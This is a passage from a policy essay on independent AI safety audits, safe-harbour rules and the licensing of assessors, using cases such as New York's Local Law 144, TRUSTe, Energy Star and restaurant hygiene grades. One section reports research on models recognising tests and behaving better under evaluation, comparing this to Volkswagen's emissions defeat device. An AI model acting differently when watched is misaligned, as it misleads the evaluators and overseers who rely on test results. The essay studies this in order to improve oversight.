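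A safe harbour therefore makes more sense for a narrow, well-understood risk than for a frontier model. If engineers agree on how to measure the error rate of a tool that reads X-rays, a certificate can cover most of the precautions that matter. Even then, the company should lose its protection if it learns of a danger and does nothing. Federal legislators have also considered a safe harbour based on disclosure. PYMNTS reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would require developers to publish their models' specifications so that doctors and other professionals could choose tools sensibly. The professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

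The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, made a strong case against any special defence. A weak certificate should not help anybody, and a rigorous one would help a careful developer under ordinary law, because courts already let a company argue that it followed good safety standards.

### Could voluntary audits become compulsory in practice?

The software industry fears that even SB 813's mild rule will push companies to buy audits defensively. The Business Software Alliance asked legislators to specify that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. Under the enacted law, failing to comply with a standard does not alone create liability, but there is no such provision for lacking an audit.

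The fear is realistic, because courts have long treated optional precautions as expected ones in negligence cases. In 1932 a federal appeals court in New York held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up weather warnings. No law required the radios, and most tug companies did not supply them. Connecticut has gone further for discrimination by AI. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), courts there would consider both evidence of a company's anti-bias testing and the lack of such testing.

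If an audit costs $500,000 and would probably prevent $5 million of harm, a company that refuses one ought to have to explain itself in court. The more serious problem is that a worried company would want a report that looked good to a jury and contained nothing a victim's lawyer could use. It might hire an auditor who wrote down as little as possible, or have its lawyers commission the work and try to keep the results confidential.

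## Does a licence or a mark show competence and earn trust?

New York City already requires some companies to buy AI audits but does not license the auditors. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use this software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor must be independent but needs no exam or accreditation.

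### What unlicensed auditors produced

The audits use simple arithmetic. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might then be sued under other laws.

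For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only where a tool "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Two companies could use identical software and only one need an audit. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They blame industry lobbying for narrowing the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt.

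An employer with bad results also has a reason to hide them, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months looking for every public audit under the law. They found 116, done by only 11 auditors, and many were poor. At least one auditor used scores from a random number generator in the calculation. In another audit, invented test data gave every group the same selection rate. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition. Auditors had disagreed about which group to use for comparison.

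Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances half of the men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but 50 more applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit disclosed enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, and under a milder assumption the figure was 28%.

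A licence could have kept out an auditor who invents scores, but it could not have supplied the missing data or made software vendors open their systems, which the auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues found very hard to do. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also left basic choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

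### An agency that missed most of the problems

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

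DCWP relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to investigate all the potential violations.

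This suggests that a licence may not identify good assessors. An office that finds one problem where another finds 17 would struggle to choose whom to license, and the safety of a frontier model is far harder to check than impact ratios. California's agency will need staff who can read an audit critically before its list of approved assessors is good evidence of competence.

### What strict approval cost medical-device makers

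After the PIP scandal, by contrast, the EU tightened its control of the notified bodies that assess medical devices. A 2017 regulation made them all apply again under stricter rules, and experts from other countries and the European Commission helped examine the applicants. Only 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021.

By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990. More than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. About 50 notified bodies had qualified by 2025.

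Strict approval of certifiers was only part of the cause. The regulation also required more evidence about each device, and many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. But the EU had set a date for compulsory certificates without knowing how many certifiers would be approved by then. The FRONTIER Act avoids that mistake because its duty to hire an IVO begins only once the first suitable licence has been granted.

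### What an AI assessor can measure

A licensing office can test assessors only for skills that exist. AI assessors can reliably show that a model is able to do something dangerous, because one clear success is enough. They can also test a model on a fixed set of questions and report its score with a margin of error.

It is much harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can, since a better prompt or more computing time might succeed where the testers failed. Ability on long tasks is also hard to measure, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Predicting how a model will behave when nobody is testing it is the hardest, because some models can recognise a test.

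In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models transcripts from both tests and real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as the likelier test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. According to Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model wrote that it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated tester. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its ordinary results had made it look somewhat safer than it was.

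Car regulators have faced this problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers had found the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to examine samples of a model's real work, which requires access to the developer's records as well as the model.

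A licence could therefore show that an assessor runs known tests properly and admits what those tests cannot establish, but not that the assessor can tell whether a frontier model is safe.

### How many organisations could qualify?

Nobody has published a count, but the size of the workforce gives a rough limit. Brundage and colleagues put it at a few hundred people at the start of 2026, including government staff. Suppose the total is 400 and governments employ 150 of them. If a credible specialist needs about 20 people, roughly the size of Apollo, the rest could staff

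250 / 20 ≈ 12 organisations.

The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, though not all of them assess AI risk. Most would qualify to assess one or two dangers, such as biological weapons or deception. Perhaps three to five could examine a whole frontier developer, and some of those would need subcontractors. Large accounting and security firms could enter the market, but at first they would hire mostly from the same few hundred people.

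A government that licensed only all-round assessors might have just one or two to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues favour licences for particular kinds of work, which would give it more choice.

### A privacy seal that bad websites bought

A licence is a government's record of whom it has approved, while a mark, such as a seal on a website, is meant for the public, who usually know much less. TRUSTe, an American organisation founded in the 1990s, sold a privacy seal to websites for up to $7,999 a year.

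Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most visited websites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested sites for spam, spyware and similar problems. He sat on the company's advisory board.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
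| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A mark is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor trust a site slightly less. Lenient certification encourages this kind of adverse selection, and it grew worse over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. He had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour in between.

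TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements and complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years.

In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. Both claims could be true even if certified sites were no better than others. A stronger objection is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for spam and harmful downloads. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. An AI certificate could mislead in the same way if it covered a company's paperwork but customers thought it covered the model. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, accused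 TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 annual re-checks, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

BBBOnLine, a rival, examined applicants more closely and seems to have done better. If its members had been no better than other sites, about seven would have failed the test. Only three did, but chance alone would produce three or fewer failures about 7% of the time. Its strictness also kept the programme small: it had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

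### Fifteen fake products with a government label

Official backing did not stop Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, from going to fake products. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) submitted 20 fake products from four fake manufacturers. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 won the label, two did not, and three had received no answer when the investigation ended.

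The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An "air cleaner" also passed, although the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. Officials asked whether the air cleaner met a safety standard and accepted an emailed confirmation. They approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. The programme mostly accepted manufacturers' own figures and required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. It rejected two of those four after following up on the required outside tests.

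GAO tested whether the Energy Star programme would catch fraudulent applications, so its results do not show how many genuine Energy Star products were inefficient. Nor did it test the programme's checks on products already in shops. But the method would suit AI well. Someone could apply to California's agency as a fake assessor, with a plausible plan and invented staff, to see whether the agency would designate them. Such a test would cost far less than a real assessor's failure.

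The embarrassment led to quick reform. Within weeks, Waters (2010) reported in *Energy Star program is under fire* that Senator Susan Collins, who had requested the investigation, planned to propose changes. Since 2011, a product can carry the label only after a recognised laboratory has tested it and an independent certifier has reviewed the results. Certifiers also re-test a sample of approved products every year. The reform closed the easiest route for fraud, but manufacturers still choose and pay the certifiers, so the conflict of interest remains.

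### Restaurant grades and a disputed success

Supporters of simple public marks often cite Los Angeles County's restaurant grades. In January 1998, after a television station used hidden cameras to film filthy kitchens, the county began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie reported that posting hygiene grades in restaurants raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut the number of people in hospital with food poisoning by 20%. Restaurants with an A also earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the grades were posted.

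Later research casts doubt on whether the grades reduced illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. The original method also showed the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their comparison with the rest of California but agreed that the fall was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the data would look much the same if the grades had done nothing for health.

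This also affects the other results, because higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, and Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to rule out leniency. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. The safest conclusion is that customers responded to a clear mark, but it is much less certain that the food became safer.

### Re-tests, published results and withdrawal

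| Scheme | Re-testing | What the public could see | Power to withdraw approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Yearly, by an auditor the employer hires | Summaries scattered across employers' websites | Auditors have no licence to lose | Few audits, many of them flawed |
| TRUSTe | Mostly self-reports and complaints | The seal, a list of members and reports on complaints | Used twice in ten years | Members worse than other sites |
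| Energy Star in 2010 | Some popular products, plus tests by competitors | The label and a list of products | Used occasionally | 15 of 20 fake products approved |
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | About two official inspections a year, mostly at random times | A grade in the window | Each inspection can lower the grade | Customers responded; health effect in doubt |

Four schemes are too few to show how much each feature matters, and they differ in many other ways. But re-testing probably matters most, because an official who never checks again has no reason to withdraw a licence or mark. Publishing results is a partial substitute for re-testing. New York's audits were poor, but because employers had to publish them, outside researchers could find faults that DCWP had missed. Several employers later replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so a public archive would have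 made the researchers' work easier.

Because developers update frontier models so often, an AI mark would also have to expire sooner than a restaurant's grade, which lasts about six months.

### What people say they want

Surveys measure how much people trust an assessor, but not whether the assessor is trustworthy, that is, whether it deserves their trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be for people to place trust well, not simply to trust more.

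In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults who should run safety tests on AI, and 72% wanted independent experts to do it. Fewer wanted the government or the companies themselves to. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, co-sponsored the poll. The question did not cover who should pay the experts, or whether people would accept slower releases or higher prices in return for their work.

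In a 2025 report by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, based on a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, about four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurances such as monitoring, human oversight and independent checks. KPMG sells such checks. The finding combines several safeguards, so it does not show what an outside assessor adds. In a publicly funded British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute from the same year, 88% thought it important that government or regulators, not just companies, could stop the use of a harmful AI product. That is closer to support for a public body than for private assessors.

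None of these surveys asked whether people believed a particular assessor's report. An experiment by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) came closer, finding in a survey of 302 people that a certification label made them more willing to trust and use AI systems described to them, especially where the stakes were high. Respondents could not check whether a label was deserved, so an undeserved label might have had the same effect.

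Outside the laboratory, people have trusted marks that did not deserve it. Hundreds of companies renewed TRUSTe's seal every year, presumably because it reassured customers. Two of GAO's fake manufacturers received enquiries from real companies that wanted to buy their products, because Energy Star listed them as partners. A government that licenses AI assessors should therefore expect people to rely on the licence before anyone knows whether it shows competence. It could give them better evidence by planting flaws in test models, as Hadfield and Clark's stress tests would allow, and publishing how many each assessor found.
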